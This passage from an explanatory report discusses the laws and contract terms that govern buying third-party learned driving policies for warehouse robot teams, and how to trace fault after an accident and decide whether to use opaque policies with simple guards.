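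Guidance for software agents seems to have similar gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to teams of AI agents, and the best reached 65.3% coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covered a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The threat list began as suggestions from generative AI, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

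### What the law requires in December 2026

Four laws show how differently legislators treat an outside supplier. Most of them regulate the finished product and reach the policy only through it.

| Law | Main duty | Start date | Does it cover a policy alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers and providers of high-risk systems must agree in writing on information, access and help | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Only through its use in a high-risk system |
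| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers must assess and reduce risks, including those from machines working together | 20 January 2027 | Generally no, unless it is a separately sold safety component |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must check outside components and report exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Probably, if a company sells it as software |
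| US connected-vehicle rule | Carmakers must keep out certain software linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 for software | A driving policy can be banned software, but the main duties fall on carmakers |

Article 25 of the AI Act may only partly meet integrators' needs. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. It is unclear whether a robot model such as Praxis-1 is general enough to count as one.

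A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose, becomes its provider. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives policy suppliers a reason to include such a statement in their licences.

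However, Article 25 doesn't directly apply to most robot teams. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties and moved machinery to a list of products that are exempt from most of the Act's articles, including Article 25. Road vehicles and many drones were already on that list. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, but they don't have to reflect Article 25.

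The article could still matter if a system is high-risk for another reason, for instance because it also assigns tasks to warehouse staff based on their individual behaviour. Breaching the duties to cooperate can then bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Even then, it may be hard to say who the supplier is. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real AI supply chains are often more complex than the roles set out in the Act. For example, two companies contributed to the compressed version of π0.5 described earlier.

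The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), fits robot teams better. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Under the regulation, several machines count as one if someone has arranged and controlled them to "function as an integral whole" for a common purpose. The manufacturer's risk assessment must then include their interactions. Eight robots under one fleet program may well meet that definition. A company that builds machinery for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the warehouse operator could be responsible for the whole team even if it bought every robot and most of the policies.

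Several of the regulation's technical requirements also apply to problems with D. A lost network connection must not create a hazard, and control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

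A policy that only drives a robot generally isn't a safety component under the regulation, because a safety component has a safety function and the machine can work without that component. Guard software sold separately could be one. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists machine-learning safety components with self-evolving behaviour among the products that need an outside assessment. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". It is therefore unclear whether a guard that finished learning before delivery needs that assessment, which is another reason to keep guards simple.

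The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. From December 2027, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use other companies' components in their products, and tell whoever maintains a component about any vulnerability they find in it. Since September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe security incident has occurred. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties fall on the company that sells the robot, not on a warehouse that only uses it.

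A downloaded policy sold commercially is probably a product under this act, although the act defines software as computer code and a file of weights fits that definition awkwardly. A hosted policy is harder to classify. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Integrated Components and Dependencies* distinguishes remote processing that belongs to the product from outside systems that the product depends on. If the robot's maker develops D, or has another company develop it under the maker's responsibility, D is probably part of the robot. If the operator subscribes to D separately, D may be only an outside dependency. The robot's maker must still consider the risks of such dependencies.

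The US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, issued in January 2025, restricts suppliers based on who controls them rather than how their software behaves. It bars carmakers from knowingly selling passenger vehicles with automated-driving or communications software from companies owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. Carmakers must also file declarations of conformity. The rule doesn't apply to warehouse robots, because it covers vehicles made mainly for public roads.

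The rule generally exempts open-source software, but defines it by whether people can read and modify the source code. It is therefore unclear how the rule treats an American policy fine-tuned from Chinese open weights. A ban by origin can keep out some suppliers that a hostile government could pressure, but it doesn't address a careless supplier elsewhere or two approved policies that don't work together.

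### Contract terms that fill the gaps

Since the law leaves the operator without much of the evidence it needs, the operator has to ask for it in the contract.

| Term | What it gives the integrator | Why a supplier might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Time to test D again before the team depends on a new version | It may need to fix a security flaw at once |
| Frozen versions | Test results that continue to apply | Running old versions for individual customers is expensive |
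| Access for testers | Evidence about D's behaviour with the warehouse's other policies | A competitor could use the answers to train a copy |
| Logs | A record of which version and settings produced each action | Storage costs money, and logs may reveal trade secrets |
| Incident reports | Warning of failures at other customers' sites | Reports may expose it to lawsuits or reveal customers' business |
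| Escrow | A copy of D if the supplier closes or withdraws it | The weights may be its most valuable asset |

Notice periods should reflect how long the tests take. Suppose D returns an action every 150 milliseconds, or 24,000 an hour for each robot. Testing three robots for 29,956 simulated hours then takes about 2.2 billion queries. If the supplier allows 1,000 queries a second, the tests take 25 days, so two weeks' notice isn't enough. At a hundredth of a cent per query, the tests also cost more than $200,000. The contract should set a rate limit and a price for test queries, or let the integrator run its simulator in the supplier's data centre.

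The supplier's objections are often reasonable. The imitation experiment described earlier suggests that copying is a real risk. An independent laboratory could reduce this risk by doing the testing under a confidentiality agreement, although the supplier would have to trust the laboratory. A supplier that freezes a version for years may also leave a known weakness in place. The contract could allow emergency fixes with immediate notice, and the warehouse could run A on all eight robots until it had tested the new version.

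The integrator can log D's actions itself, so it needs the supplier's logs only for what happens on the server, such as changes to the system prompt. Incident reports can leave out the customer's name and still give the version, the conditions and the failure.

Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits D's weights and the program that runs them with a neutral company, which releases them if certain events occur. The deposit may be incomplete, so the escrow company should install it once and check that it gives the same answers as the live service. Even a complete deposit won't help during an outage, because installing it takes too long.

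A warehouse with eight robots has little bargaining power with a supplier worth billions of dollars. Article 25 allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary contract terms for high-risk systems, which smaller buyers elsewhere could copy. If the supplier still refuses a term, the integrator should record the missing evidence in the assurance case and restrict D's use accordingly. For example, if the supplier won't provide frozen versions, the integrator might run D on one robot instead of three.

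### Tracing fault after an accident

Suppose a robot running D stops suddenly at a junction. The robot behind it, which runs A, brakes hard, and a crate falls on a worker's foot. The guard worked as designed. D's supplier says that a robot is always allowed to stop, and the team that trained A says that A kept its usual distance.

Investigators can replay the recorded situation in a simulator and change one thing at a time. They might find that the crate stays in place if A drives the first robot, if C drives the second, or if the stack is lower. The accident then has several causes, and investigators can't tell from the replays alone who is to blame. If the policies choose actions at random, investigators have to run many replays of each version and compare how often the crate falls.

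Responsibility depends on what each party promised. If D's supplier promised in the contract that D would stop suddenly only for an obstacle, and the logs show that the junction was clear, the supplier broke its promise. If the contract didn't cover stopping, the integrator combined two policies without checking whether one could follow the other safely. The integrator should take responsibility for compatibility by default, because no supplier knows the whole team.

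Investigators need records from every robot, including its observations, actions, messages, policy version and guard interventions. The robots' clocks also have to agree. When two robots approach each other at 4 metres per second, a clock error of a tenth of a second changes the calculated distance between them by 40 centimetres, which may be enough to blame the wrong one. Investigators can replay D's part only if the supplier still has the version that was running. Immediately after an accident, the operator should ask the supplier to preserve that version, even if nobody yet suspects D.

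An injured person may not have to settle these questions before claiming compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It allows claims against the manufacturer of the whole product and, in many cases, the manufacturer of a defective component. A digital service that a product can't work without can count as a component. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. A supplier with poor logs may therefore find it harder to defend itself.

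### Whether to admit an opaque policy at all

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black-box models in high-stakes settings and use models that are understandable from the start. Rudin reasoned that explanations of a black box can be wrong, and that an understandable model often performs just as well. The main examples came from criminal justice and medicine, so applying the argument to robots extends it. The argument fits traffic at a warehouse junction, where a few written rules might work as well as D. It is harder to apply to a robot that has to recognise and grip unfamiliar objects, because there may be no understandable model that performs as well.

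Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in dependable systems, defend guarded use in a 2024 paper. They consider it infeasible to understand a learned component as completely as critical software normally requires, so they recommend trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also acknowledge a serious difficulty with this approach. A guard often needs machine learning itself to perceive its surroundings, as when a guard on a driverless car has to recognise other road users.

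The choice depends largely on whether a simple guard can detect the danger and has a safe action to take. In the warehouse, a distance sensor can detect most obstacles and a robot can usually stop, so the collision risk of using D with a guard seems acceptable. The guard offers much less protection against failures of teamwork, which Imani and Lan see as the main danger. Two robots carrying a heavy load together over a walkway may have no safe way to stop if one of them suddenly lets go. Until someone designs a guard for that case, the operator should keep D off those two robots.
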